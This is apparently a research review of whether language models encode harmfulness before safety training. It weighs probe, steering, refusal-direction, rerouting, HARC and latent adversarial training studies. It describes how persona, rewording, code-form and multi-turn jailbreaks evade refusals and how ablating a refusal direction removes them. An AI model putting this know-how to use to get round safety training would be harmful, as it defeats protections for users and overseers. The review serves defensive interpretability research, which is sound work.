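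Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in base and instruct models. On AdvBench, probes were 33% to 47% accurate on three base models and 34% to 43% accurate on the instruct versions. If probes mostly detect wording, they should score similarly on base and chat models. That could also explain the similar scores that Zhou and colleagues took as evidence that pretraining teaches ethical concepts.

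Part of the collapse may come from the threshold. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, even though the probes still ranked toxic prompts above harmless ones more often than not. Likewise, a probe could score the bomb prompt higher than the bread prompt and still flag both. Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures can't distinguish such a probe from one that gives both prompts the same score.

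#### Hard negatives

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, measured ranking and thresholds separately on pairs of requests about the same topic. One request in a pair might be to analyse a malicious program after an attack, and the other to adapt the program for use. Language models wrote candidate pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each one by hand. The probes had been trained on harmful requests from AdvBench and ordinary instructions, which are easy to tell apart.

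On 70 such pairs, the AUC of probes on five models fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.701 and 0.860. The probes still scored the harmful request above its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, so their scores reflected more than the topic. But at the original thresholds, they blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in these pairs, compared with at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts. This suggests that XSTest, the source of the hard negatives used in rerouting, leaves much of the boundary between harmful and harmless requests untested.

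Word-only classifiers with the same training fell much further, to between 0.535 and 0.567. This is some of the better evidence that activations carry information beyond vocabulary. Tsatsos's text-only comparison is less consistent. On XSTest, the best text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.728, well below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, it had 0.640 and the probes had 0.669 to 0.840, with an advantage of only 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B.

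Tsatsos's alarming but harmless prompts also came from OR-Bench, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of them. At the same threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some of the probes' apparent mistakes may be labeling errors. Still, the probes seem to respond partly to how alarming a prompt sounds.

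The choice of harmless prompts also affects whether a harm signal appears to survive translation. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes in English on two instruct models and tested them on translations into nine languages. The following table compares some of their AUCs with those of Schwarz and Tsatsos:

| Probe | Easy negatives | Hard negatives |
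|---|---|---|
| Schwarz, five models | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Schwarz, words only | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 |
| Tsatsos, trained on XSTest | 0.944–0.998 | 0.669–0.840 |
| Balani and Panda, Qwen, English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Balani and Panda, Qwen, French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Balani and Panda, Qwen, Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Balani and Panda, Qwen, Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Balani and Panda argue against the conclusion of *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, which relied on clearly harmless prompts. Their second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, showed the same pattern. Poor translation doesn't seem to fully explain it. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts scored similarly when Balani and Panda translated them back into English, but on Qwen the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, compared with 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Languages that the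 model splits into many tokens per word tended to do worse, though with nine languages this is hard to separate from how much text the model had seen in each.

The high scores in English and French may overstate how well the probes detect harm. For French, Balani and Panda trained the probe on all the English prompts and tested it on translations of those same prompts, so it may have recognised individual questions. For English, they used different prompts for training and testing, but they don't say whether they kept whole types of prompt out of the training set, as Tsatsos did. Tsatsos's probes on instruct models had lower AUCs, 0.90 to 0.95 on XSTest, and the stricter test may explain some of the gap.

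#### An untrained network

The last control is a network with the same architecture but random weights. Darade and Thorat's arithmetic probes partly succeeded on such networks. If a harm probe worked as well on an untrained network as on a trained one, its success would not show that the model had learned about harm.

The gap between trained and untrained networks on hard negatives would be the useful measure, but neither Zhou and colleagues nor Tsatsos reports it. A word-only classifier is a partial substitute, but it can't represent word order or combinations of distant words, as an untrained transformer might. An untrained network would therefore be a stricter baseline for Tsatsos's 0.15 to 0.20 advantage on XSTest.

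### Bad probes and missing signals

When a probe fails on hard negatives, the model may still contain the information the probe needed. A probe trained on AdvBench and ordinary instructions can succeed by using differences in phrasing, so its training doesn't require it to detect harm. In Schwarz's experiments, probes did much better when trained directly on the matched pairs, reaching AUCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on pairs they had not seen. But word-only classifiers trained on the same pairs reached about 0.955, evidently because the language models that wrote the pairs had left some verbal clues. This weakens the probes' scores as evidence of a harm signal.

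Schwarz got stronger evidence by fitting a method on about 3,000 other requests, from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, and testing it on the 70 pairs. The method took the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests and corrected for how activations normally vary. It gave AUCs of 0.945 to 0.974 and ranked the harmful request higher in every pair. So these three chat models did contain information that distinguished closely matched requests, and the method found it without any labels from the pairs. The right comparison would be a word-only classifier trained on the same 3,000 requests, but the word-only classifiers that Schwarz transferred to the pairs were trained only on AdvBench and ordinary instructions.

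The models include versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that their publishers had modified to refuse less often. The harm signal in these versions is therefore unlikely to be just a plan to refuse. But the models had been through instruction tuning, so the result doesn't show what models learn from pretraining alone.

Wang and colleagues give another reason not to attribute the probe's failure to the model. They asked three instruct models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models classified 96.5% to 100% correctly, including on the datasets where the probes had failed. This was a fairly easy test because the prompts were not hard negatives, but the models could clearly use information that the probes had missed.

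The signal may also depend on what the model is asked to do with the prompt. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that harm probes transferred better to new datasets when the prompt ended with a suffix asking for a classification. The benefit over a neutral suffix appeared in Llama and Gemma but not clearly in Qwen, and the paper doesn't claim to have found a verified harm concept. If the suffix leads a model to compute more about harm, probing after it would overstate what the model computes when a user simply makes a request.

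Different probes may also not find the same thing. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) separated harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models, including base models, with AUCs above 0.96. Two ways of summarising the tokens at the same layer gave harm directions 73 degrees apart, and removing one left detection largely intact. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction specific to its method, not a unique feature of the model. If safety training works by rerouting an existing signal to behaviour, this makes it harder to say which signal.

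### Decodable, but perhaps not computed

The evidence supports the claim that probes could decode harm before training on the model's internal representations, at least for plain requests in English. Tsatsos's results extend this to base models, on prompts whose alarming words don't reveal whether the request is harmful. But the probes make many mistakes on requests that merely sound dangerous, so they decode something closer to apparent harm than to actual harm.

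None of these experiments shows that the models computed harm, because a linear probe can itself add separate signals for topic and intent, as in the toy model. Schwarz's pairs keep the topic the same and change what the person wants to do, so a probe could rank the two requests correctly even if the model represented the requested action and nothing more general. Exclusive-or prompts, like the earlier ones about smoke alarms and gas burners, would be a better test.

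Balani and Panda's layer results are mild evidence that models do some of the processing needed to identify harm. On Qwen, the best layer for English was 13 with easy negatives and 23 with hard ones. On Aya-Expanse, the best layers were 3 and 20. If the later layers only preserved the words, there would be little reason for hard cases to become easiest to separate so much later. But the additional processing might only work out intent, without combining it with topic into a judgment of harm.

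The evidence about disguised requests is even weaker for Mistral. Zou and colleagues' probes show that a linear readout could detect harm in Mistral's answers. Evidence that it recognised harm in the requests has to come from experiments such as Zhou and colleagues' three-way test, which may have detected the disguise rather than the harm.

The effect on the odds is therefore small. The earlier illustration gave probabilities of 56% to a prior harm concept, 42% to assembly and 3% to a detector built from scratch. If probes would succeed with probability 0.95 given a prior concept, 0.9 given assembly and 0.5 given a detector built from scratch, their success changes those figures to about 58%, 41% and 2%. Being able to read harm from the model before the training is evidence against a detector built from scratch, but it barely helps distinguish a prior concept from assembly, because in both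 cases the model already had the ingredients.

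## Whether the model used its harm signal before the training

A probe can read a signal that has no effect on what a model does. In the arithmetic network that Darade and Thorat studied, probes at one token could read the quotient well in both early and late layers. Yet when the researchers blocked the output positions from reading that token in layers 4 to 9, the network still got 99.75% of the answers right. To find out whether a model uses a harm signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes.

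Adding a harm direction to the model's activations on a harmless request tests whether later layers can respond to it, and removing it on a harmful request tests whether refusal depends on it. Later layers may respond to the direction even if the model still refuses without it, because other signals can also cause refusal. A direction that makes a model refuse might represent harm or only a tendency to refuse, so a good test also checks whether the model labels the request as harmful.

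### Pulling harmfulness and refusal apart

Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction passes both tests for refusal, but it mixes harmfulness with refusal. Ablating it could therefore have stopped the model from recognizing harm, or only from refusing after it recognized harm.

Information about harm, at least, seems to survive when refusal is removed. Llorente-Saguer tested small models whose publishers had used Arditi and colleagues' method to remove refusal from the weights. Harm directions separated harmful from harmless prompts just as well in these models as in the ordinary instruct versions, with AUCs within 0.003 of each other. So this readable information isn't enough to make a model refuse.

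Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, changed the harmfulness and refusal signals separately. They had noticed that instruct models refuse much less without the formatting tokens between the request and the reply. This suggested that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens, after the model has read the whole request. They therefore compared the activation at the request's last token with that at the last formatting token.

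The most informative prompts were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused, because the model's behaviour did not match whether the request was harmful. At the request's last token, the activations grouped by harm, so harmful requests that the model answered were closer to harmful requests that it refused. At the last formatting token, the activations grouped by behaviour, so harmful requests that the model answered were closer to harmless requests that it answered.

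Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama-2 the cosine between them was only about 0.1. Adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, however, so refusal rates can't distinguish them. The researchers needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to opposite words. They described what a user wanted, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

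| The user wants to make | Unchanged model | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| A bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

When the model is asked whether a bomb is harmful, the refusal direction produces "No", even though that answer means the bomb is harmless. This direction seems to push the model towards words of refusal whatever they mean in context. The harmfulness direction produces "Certainly" in answer to the same question and a refusal in response to an ordinary request, so it can't simply favour particular words. This is good evidence that information along the harmfulness direction can affect both the model's judgement and its refusals.

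A reader pointed out under the online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words. They added that without the instruction to choose between two words, the steered model sometimes ignores the question and declines, and sometimes answers with something like "No".

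The harmfulness direction is also ambiguous. It contains whatever distinguishes the harmful requests from the harmless ones, which could include a dangerous topic and a hostile intent as separate features. Adding those features to the cake request would also lead to "Certainly", because the model could combine them when the question asks it to judge harm, even if it had not combined them while reading the request. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more across categories of risk than refusal directions do, which fits a set of separate features slightly better than a single concept of harm.

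### How strongly harm drives refusal

Steering experiments show that strengthening the harm signal already makes instruct models refuse. This is evidence against the simplest form of coupling, in which refusal didn't depend on the harm signal before the internals-based training. A stronger case for prior knowledge is that the connection existed but was too weak, or that disguising requests interfered with it.

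Zhao and colleagues found some evidence of interference. The refusal signal was generally low on jailbreak prompts, but on some of them the activation at the request's last token stayed on the harmful side, as one would expect if the model detected the harm and answered anyway. When they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness signal changed very little.

Removing the harm signal has much less effect on refusals than adding it. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* (Maruyama and Pace, 2026) computed directions for seven kinds of harm at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released intermediate versions. Adding a direction could push the refusal rate close to 100%, but subtracting it lowered the rate only modestly. Maruyama and Pace infer that harmfulness is one of several inputs to refusal. The model may also hold copies of the information elsewhere,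 as Llorente-Saguer's two nearly perpendicular harm directions suggest.

Steering a model along the harm direction also doesn't necessarily single out harmful requests. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied models that an attack had stopped from refusing, and reports that adding the harm direction never restored refusals without also causing refusals of harmless requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* adds that steering along a single direction produces uniform behaviour even where different refusals depend on different features. Steering shows that a model can respond to a direction, but it may reveal little about which features the model normally relies on.

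### Refusal in base models

If a base model refuses harmful requests, pretraining alone must have connected something about those requests to refusal. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports refusal rates of 15% to 48% for base models, a range that includes the 21% that Du and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B. In each model, the researchers identified a small set of components, with under 1% of the parameters, that seemed to produce the refusals. Disabling these components cut the refusal rate to at most 0.63%. When the researchers kept only these components, the model refused every harmful query in the test. Components that refuse everything would produce the same result, so it is weak evidence that they respond to harm.

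"Pretraining alone" is also an ambiguous term, because web text gathered since late 2022 can contain ChatGPT's refusals, and some developers add instruction data to the pretraining mixture. A recent base model may therefore have learned to refuse from examples, much as an instruct model does. LLaMA 1 7B, whose training text predates ChatGPT, also refuses many harmful requests, though often in short, blunt statements. Ablating a refusal direction barely changes how often it refuses. In the base version of Gemma 2 9B, however, adding the chat model's refusal direction can cause refusals, and ablating it can prevent them.

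Maruyama and Pace's results suggest how the connection develops. They added directions from different stages of Olmo's training to the finished instruct model. Directions from early in pretraining separated their original test prompts well, apparently because of vocabulary, but tended to make the model incoherent when used for steering. Pretraining directions from about step 100,000 onward raised refusals predictably. Directions from any post-training stage raised them much more, even when added at low strength. So by the middle of pretraining, Olmo had developed something that its later refusal mechanism could respond to, but post-training greatly increased the response. Du and colleagues found a sharper contrast in Llama, where the base model's direction had almost no effect on the finished model.

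### Following the signal into the answer

HARC, the method of Chua and colleagues, starts from the possibility that a model recognises harm only after it has begun to answer. It uses four directions. Two come from the prompt and follow Zhao and colleagues' recipe, with 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The other two come from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of the answer:

$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{refusal}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}}.$$

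Here $\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}}$ is the average for harmful answers, $\bar{h}_{\text{benign}}$ for ordinary helpful answers and $\bar{h}_{\text{refusal}}$ for refusals. Because the models normally refuse harmful prompts, the researchers ablated the prompt's refusal direction to get harmful answers.

They then measured successful attacks of three kinds along these directions. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the pattern was:

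| Disguise | Harm signal on the prompt | Refusal signal on the prompt | Harm signal in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona for the model to adopt | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Reworded request | Negative | Present | Strong |
| Request in the form of code | Near zero | Near zero | Moderate |

The persona result agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that some disguises suppress refusal but leave the harm signal in place. The persona result is the best evidence here that a model detected the harm in a disguised request before answering. However, the persona comparison included no harmless requests in the same disguise, so part of the signal may be a response to the persona text.

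When harmful requests were reworded, the harm signal was lower than on ordinary harmless prompts. The model seems to have represented these requests as harmless, so training had no existing recognition of harm to connect to refusal. This may vary with the model and how the request is disguised. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from Qwen2's own harmfulness signal, and it was 75% accurate on prompts that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

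The refusal readings are harder to explain. The reworded requests activated the prompt's refusal direction, yet the model complied. The answer's refusal direction was also strongly active while the model was giving the harmful answer, under both the persona and the rewording. Chua and colleagues think this signal arrives too late to change what the model does. They may be right, but a model can still comply while a direction named "refusal" is strongly active, so readings along the direction named "harm" need the same caution.

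### Whether the model knows what it is writing

Chua and colleagues conclude from the answers that the model "knows what it is producing". But their harm direction for answers comes from contrasting harmful text with benign text, and it may also reflect other differences between the two. Their examples, the start of some bomb-making instructions and a list of books on Roman history, also differ in subject, tone and whether they give instructions.

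A language model has to keep track of what it is writing to continue it, so while it writes about explosives, its activations will contain information about explosives, whether or not anything in the model marks the text as harmful. An account of how engineers demolish a bridge might score highly on the same direction. Harmless answers on dangerous subjects would be the natural control, just as hard negatives are for requests.

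The code result suggests that the signal reflects content or style. If the model recognised that it was producing something harmful, the signal might be similar in prose and code, but it was only moderate when the form changed. The model may have only partly recognised the harm in code, as Chua and colleagues suggest, and their measurements can't rule this out. The prompt and answer harm directions may also measure different properties in some models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their cosine similarity was only 0.19 at layer 12 and 0.31 at layer 27.

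### What HARC's success shows

HARC then trains the model so that both the harm and refusal directions activate on harmful prompts and neither activates on harmless ones. The training objective includes similar terms for the answers. The average attack success rate fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B, and from 61.8% to 6.4% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

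A judge model scores each answer from 1 to 5, and the reported rate is the average score minus 1, divided by 4, rather than the share of attempts that succeed. A rate of 10% could mean that one answer in ten complies fully and the rest are clean refusals, or that none complies but four in ten are vague warnings with a score of 2 and the rest are clean refusals.

Much of the reduction comes from ordinary refusal training, which is one part of HARC. Chua and colleagues added the parts one at a time and averaged the results over three attacks. The refusal columns show how often the models refused XSTest's harmless prompts:

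| Training | Llama, attacks | Llama, refusals | Qwen, attacks | Qwen, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 10.9% | 63.1% | 9.1% |
| Refusal text only | 18.0% | 23.9% | 31.2% | 33.9% |
| With a term preserving ordinary behaviour | 23.3% | 6.5% | 40.0% | 9.6% |
| With prompt directions as well | 12.0% | 3.9% | 14.7% | 5.7% |
| With answer directions instead | 11.3% | 7.8% | 21.7% | 10.4% |
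| With both sets of directions | 12.0% | 3.5% | 17.3% | 2.6% |

The third row is the fairest baseline for the directions. Compared with it, the full method roughly halves the success rate of attacks on Llama and cuts it by slightly more than half on Qwen, while reducing refusals of harmless prompts. Merely making the models more cautious would not do both, so the directions evidently contain something useful for separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

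It is less clear that the training connected an existing harm signal to refusal. The loss on a harmful prompt is the sum of a penalty for a low harm signal and a penalty for a low refusal signal, and neither penalty depends on the other signal. Suppose a prompt scores 0.3 on harm and −0.1 on refusal, and the target for both is 0.5. The loss is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. If the model learns to raise its refusal signal to 0.5 in response to the topic alone, the loss drops to 0.2 without any use of the harm signal. The training was designed to couple the two signals, but a new detector that activates both directions would also reduce the loss.

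Chua and colleagues argue that the loss can only amplify a signal that is already there, because it gives almost no push to activations at right angles to a direction. They use this to explain why attacks in the form of code still scored 29.0% on Llama, down from 35.0%. The formula for the cosine implies the opposite. If $v$ has length one and $p$ is the cosine between $v$ and an activation $h$, then

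$$\lVert \nabla_h\, p \rVert = \frac{\sqrt{1 - p^2}}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

For an activation of a given length, the loss pushes hardest when $p$ = 0, where the activation is at right angles to the direction. The loss could therefore create a signal along the direction where there was none. A more likely reason for the weak result is that the harmful training prompts were direct requests, which look nothing like code.

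Reworded requests provide some evidence that HARC does more than connect signals. Before the training, Llama's harm signal on these requests was negative. Adding only the prompt directions to the baseline cut the success rate of the rewording attack from 18% to 8%, and after the full training, the activations on reworded requests had moved close to those on plainly harmful ones. The training changed what the model recognized as harmful, because it now represented as harmful a kind of request it had previously represented as harmless.

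The directions also changed during the training. Every 200 steps, HARC computes new directions from the partly trained model and mixes them with the old ones at a weight of 30%. In a run of 4,000 steps, the original directions end up with a weight of about $0.7^{19}$, or 0.1%. The later directions may still be similar to the original ones, but HARC's success can't show that the original signal would have been enough. The run also processed about 96,000 examples, 40 times as many as the rerouting run on Mistral, which gave the model more opportunity to learn something new.

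### Recognition before the answer and during it

Even if the harm signal in the answer is genuine, it doesn't show that the model recognised the request as harmful, because the model may have detected the harm only while writing the answer. Similarly, someone who agrees to translate a letter aloud may realise only halfway through that it is a threat.

Rerouting could work even if the model recognises harm only while it is answering. The training acts mainly on harmful answers, and the rerouted models often begin to comply before their text breaks down. A signal that first appears in the answer's opening tokens would be early enough to cause the breakdown. So even if rerouting worked entirely by using an existing signal, this would support only the weaker claim that Mistral recognised harmful text as it wrote it, not that it knew the requests were harmful.

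Latent adversarial training usually needs a cue earlier, in the prompt itself, because it trains the model to refuse from the first word. If a disguise removes the harm signal from the prompt, as rewording seems to do in Llama, a model that learns to refuse such requests immediately must have become better at recognizing harm or found some other cue. With a persona, the harm signal is still present before the answer starts, so the training can use it.

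Mistral's hand-written disguises included role-play, so they probably resemble the persona case more than the other cases. However, Chua and colleagues found that the harm and refusal directions on the prompt were more entangled in a later version of the model, Mistral-7B-v0.3, than in Llama or Gemma. A high reading along Mistral's harm direction could therefore partly reflect a tendency to refuse.

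## How activations and features differ before and after the training

Researchers can run the same text through the original and rerouted models and compare their activations and features. If rerouting connected an existing harm signal to the model's behaviour, that signal should look much the same in both models, and the differences should appear in the processing that follows it. If rerouting built a new detector, the rerouted model should contain something that separates harmful from harmless text and has no counterpart in the original.

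### Where rerouting changes the activations

Zou and colleagues gave the original and the rerouted Llama-3-8B-Instruct the opening words of a harmful answer and computed the cosine similarity between the two models' activations at several layers. At layer 5 the activations stayed nearly the same. From layer 10 they diverged sharply while the model was still processing the supplied opening. Mistral showed the same pattern on the same openings. When the researchers disguised the spelling of the key word, Mistral's activations diverged only after it had begun to generate text. They describe this delay as common under attack.

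The layer where the change starts is weak evidence of where the model detects harm, because the rerouting loss compares activations only at layers 10 and 20. The adapters also cover layers 0 to 9, and a detector there might hardly change the cosine. If an activation has length 10 and a new detector adds a perpendicular vector of length 1, the cosine between the old and new activations is 10/√101, or about 0.995. A later layer could easily use the added vector, but a plot of cosines would look flat.

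The activations also often grew much longer after the divergence, although the loss ignores length. Rerouting may simply add a large vector on top of the original activation. If $v$ is at right angles to $h$, then

$$\cos(h,\, h+v) = \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h \rVert^2 + \lVert v \rVert^2}}.$$

If $h$ has length 10 and $v$ has length 30, the cosine drops to 0.32. Llama and Mistral rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer processes it, so the original content, including any old harm signal, would reach the next layer at about a third of its former strength. This can't be the whole explanation, since on one of the openings the activations at layer 10 changed direction without growing much.

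The delay with the disguised spelling is more informative, because it evidently means that the trigger depends on what the text is about. A harm signal that builds up as the model writes could cause this delay, but so could a signal for the topic. The analysis does not distinguish them, because it used only openings of harmful answers and no harmless texts on the same subjects.

### The same information on a larger scale

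Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, compared the same two Llama models on the circuit breaker and retain sets. They took 2,400 answers from each set and recorded the activation of every token. For each model, they trained a small neural network to predict which set a token came from. Accuracy on test tokens was 99.7% for the original model and 99.9% for the rerouted one.

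They also used principal component analysis, which finds, without labels, the axes along which the data vary most. In the original model, the first two axes covered only 6.7% of the variance and barely separated the two sets, but in the rerouted model the sets formed distinct clusters.

A probe can do almost equally well on both models even when their main axes look very different. Suppose the averages of the harmful and harmless groups are 4 apart along some direction, and each group has a standard deviation of 1. A boundary halfway between the averages classifies about 98% of cases correctly. The variance along this direction is 1² + 2² = 5, so if several other directions have a variance of 20, the harm direction will not be among the main axes. Now suppose training moves the averages 20 apart. The variance rises to 1² + 10² = 101 and the harm direction becomes the first axis, but the probe's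 accuracy only rises from about 98% to nearly 100%.

Rerouting therefore seems to have enlarged a difference that was already there, which resembles amplification. However, the clear clusters are almost guaranteed, because the loss pushed the activations apart on these same texts. A new detector that added a large vector in a new direction would also produce such clusters.

The 99.7% for the original model is more informative, but it probably overstates how well the model separated harm. The two sets differ in style and source as well as in harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues also describe splitting the data by token, so tokens from one answer could appear in both the training and test data. They read the original model at layer 31 and the rerouted one at layer 20, which makes the plots harder to compare. But they chose layer 31 because later layers generally separate the sets better, which should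 have favoured the original model.

### Shared blind spots

Another way to compare the models is to study texts on which rerouting fails. An automated version of the multi-turn attack Crescendo, run by Bullwinkel and colleagues, succeeded in 64.2% of attempts against the original Llama and 54.2% against the rerouted one. They then studied five conversations in which the attack succeeded, keeping the final harmful answer word for word the same and varying how much of the preceding conversation they gave the model.

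In both models, the probes tended to label a smaller share of the answer's tokens as harmful when more of the conversation preceded the answer. Adding a single earlier turn was usually enough to lower the share sharply, and replacing the conversation with a plain harmful request raised it again. The answer's wording never changed, so these differences must come from the context.

Shared blind spots like this favour coupling. Suppose a model's original harm signal misses 20% of a set of attacks, and the rerouted model also fails on 20%. If rerouting works through the original signal, both should fail on mostly the same attacks, so close to 20% would defeat both. If rerouting built a detector that relies on unrelated cues, the failures would be independent, and only about 4% would defeat both.

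The rerouted model's low readings may instead reflect how the researchers chose the conversations. All five were attacks that had already succeeded against that model. A probe on it probably detects mainly whether rerouting has taken effect. Rerouting had not taken effect in these conversations, so a low reading was nearly certain. The original model's low readings are better evidence, because that model could have complied while its harm signal was high.

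Assembling a detector from existing signals could also produce shared blind spots. If a long conversation weakens the model's signal for hostile intent, any detector that uses this signal will fail, whether or not the model combined intent with topic before the training. Shared blind spots are therefore strong evidence against a detector built from scratch, but only weak evidence against one assembled from existing signals.

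The probes and the adapters also learned from the same data, in which the harmful requests were short. Both may have learned to associate harmful answers with short prompts, in which case any earlier conversation would cause errors. The sharp drop after one added turn fits this explanation. Placing unrelated small talk before a plain harmful request would have tested it. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it is difficult to know how far their probes capture the model's own notion of harmfulness.

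Zou and colleagues' results allow a rougher comparison that doesn't depend on choosing failures in advance. They tested a linear probe on the original models, and rerouting, against the same five settings. Dividing each attack success rate by the original model's rate gives the share of successes that remain:

| | Mistral, probe | Mistral, rerouting | Llama-3, probe | Llama-3, rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
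| Plain requests | 29% | 8% | 53% | 10% |
| Hand-written disguises | 10% | 9% | 20% | 0% |
| Rewordings by another model | 32% | 20% | 48% | 12% |
| GCG | 20% | 13% | 26% | 6% |
| Optimised embeddings | 18% | 17% | 21% | 12% |

If the probe and rerouting missed the same kinds of requests, they should leave the most successes in the same rows. Rewordings fit this prediction, since they are among the hardest cases in every column. Plain requests don't fit it, because the probe left 29% and 53% of those successes, while rerouting left only 8% and 10%. The plain requests that Llama answers are probably ones that don't sound very harmful, and rerouting stopped most of them anyway. Either rerouting responds to something the original signal lacked, or this probe measured that signal poorly. Five averages can't settle which, and comparing the errors request by request would be a better test.

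### Latent adversarial training and the refusal direction

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared Llama-2-7B-chat before and after LAT. They trained one version of the model with perturbations at layer 4 and another with perturbations of the token embeddings. They used Casper and colleagues' untargeted method, so the results may not apply to the targeted version that Sheshadri and colleagues tested on Llama-3.

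They paired 100 harmful instructions with 100 harmless ones and subtracted the activations within each pair, taken from layer 14 at the last token. They used singular value decomposition to find the direction that best accounted for these differences, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on.

| Model | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 49% | 5% |
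| With embedding perturbations | 44% | 5% |
| With latent perturbations | 54% | 20% |

The 20% may not be a second harm signal that LAT created, because a direction can account for a large share of the differences between harmful and harmless prompts without separating them on average. Suppose two pairs of prompts have the differences (5, 1) and (5, −1). The squared lengths add up to 52, of which the first direction accounts for 50, or 96%, and the second for 4%. If the differences change to (5, 3) and (5, −3), the shares become 74% and 26%, but the differences along the second direction still average to zero. Such a direction might instead reflect differences between kinds of request. Abbas and colleagues did not test whether their second direction affects refusal.

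In plots of the first two principal components at four layers, harmful and harmless prompts were less separated after LAT than before. A clear new harm detector should separate them more, but these plots can miss a signal that a probe would find, as they did in the original Llama-3.

The researchers also computed a refusal direction for each model, using Arditi and colleagues' recipe, and removed it from that model or from another. They then counted refusals on 520 harmful requests:

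| Model | Own direction removed | Original model's direction removed | LAT model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| With embedding perturbations | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| With latent perturbations | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

Removing the LAT model's refusal direction from the original model prevented more refusals than removing the original model's own direction. This removal should have done little if LAT had built a new feature for refusing, so the original model must already have relied on something close to the LAT model's direction. LAT therefore seems to have sharpened an existing signal, which made its direction easier to estimate. The middle row supports this reading. The model with embedding perturbations looks robust to the removal of its own direction, but removing the LAT model's direction cuts its refusals to 13.7%, so its own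 direction was probably a poor estimate of the signal it used.

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT made the model more vulnerable to the removal of its own direction. The evidence is weak, since the difference between 16.9% and 20.4% is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The sharpened signal also mixes harmfulness with refusal, so removing it can't show whether LAT strengthened the link from an old harm signal to refusal or improved the harm signal itself.

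### Which inputs a weight change affects

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) examined changes in the weights as well as the activations. They studied three methods that train on text: fine-tuning on refusals, DPO, and unlearning, which also makes unwanted answers less likely. Let $\Delta W$ be a layer's weights after the training minus its weights before. Its effect on an input $a$ is a sum of simple parts:

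$$\Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i\, (v_i \cdot a).$$

In each part, $v_i$ is the direction the change reads from, $u_i$ is the direction it writes to, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. Jain and colleagues found that the reading directions lined up much more with unsafe inputs than with safe ones, so the change had almost no effect on safe inputs. The writing directions were nearly at right angles to those of the old weights. Unsafe inputs therefore gained a component that the old weights in that layer could not have produced, and their activations formed a separate cluster.

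This pattern looks like coupling, because the new weights read a signal for unsafe inputs and write it somewhere new. But the same training also changed earlier layers, which affect the input to a late layer, so the training might have created the signal too.

The researchers' main experiments give a reason to take that possibility seriously. The experiments used small transformers trained from scratch on an artificial language, in which each input combines a task with something to perform it on, and some combinations count as unsafe. In the researchers' English illustration, designing a bomb is unsafe, but designing a bicycle and recounting the history of bombs are both safe. Neither the task nor its object alone determines whether a request is safe, much as with topic and intent in the earlier toy model.

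Before the safety training, the small models learned to carry out the tasks. The correct output did not depend on which combinations of task and object the researchers would later call unsafe, so the models had no apparent reason to compute whether a combination was unsafe. The safety training presumably had to build a detector from the task and its object, yet it still produced a small weight change that acted mainly on unsafe inputs. A small, specialised change in a real model is therefore weak evidence that the model already computed whether requests were harmful.

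Attacks that succeeded against these small models produced activations resembling those of safe inputs, and the weight change hardly affected them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found something similar in the two Llama models. A detector newly built by training can evidently fail in the same way as one that uses a concept of harm the model already had.

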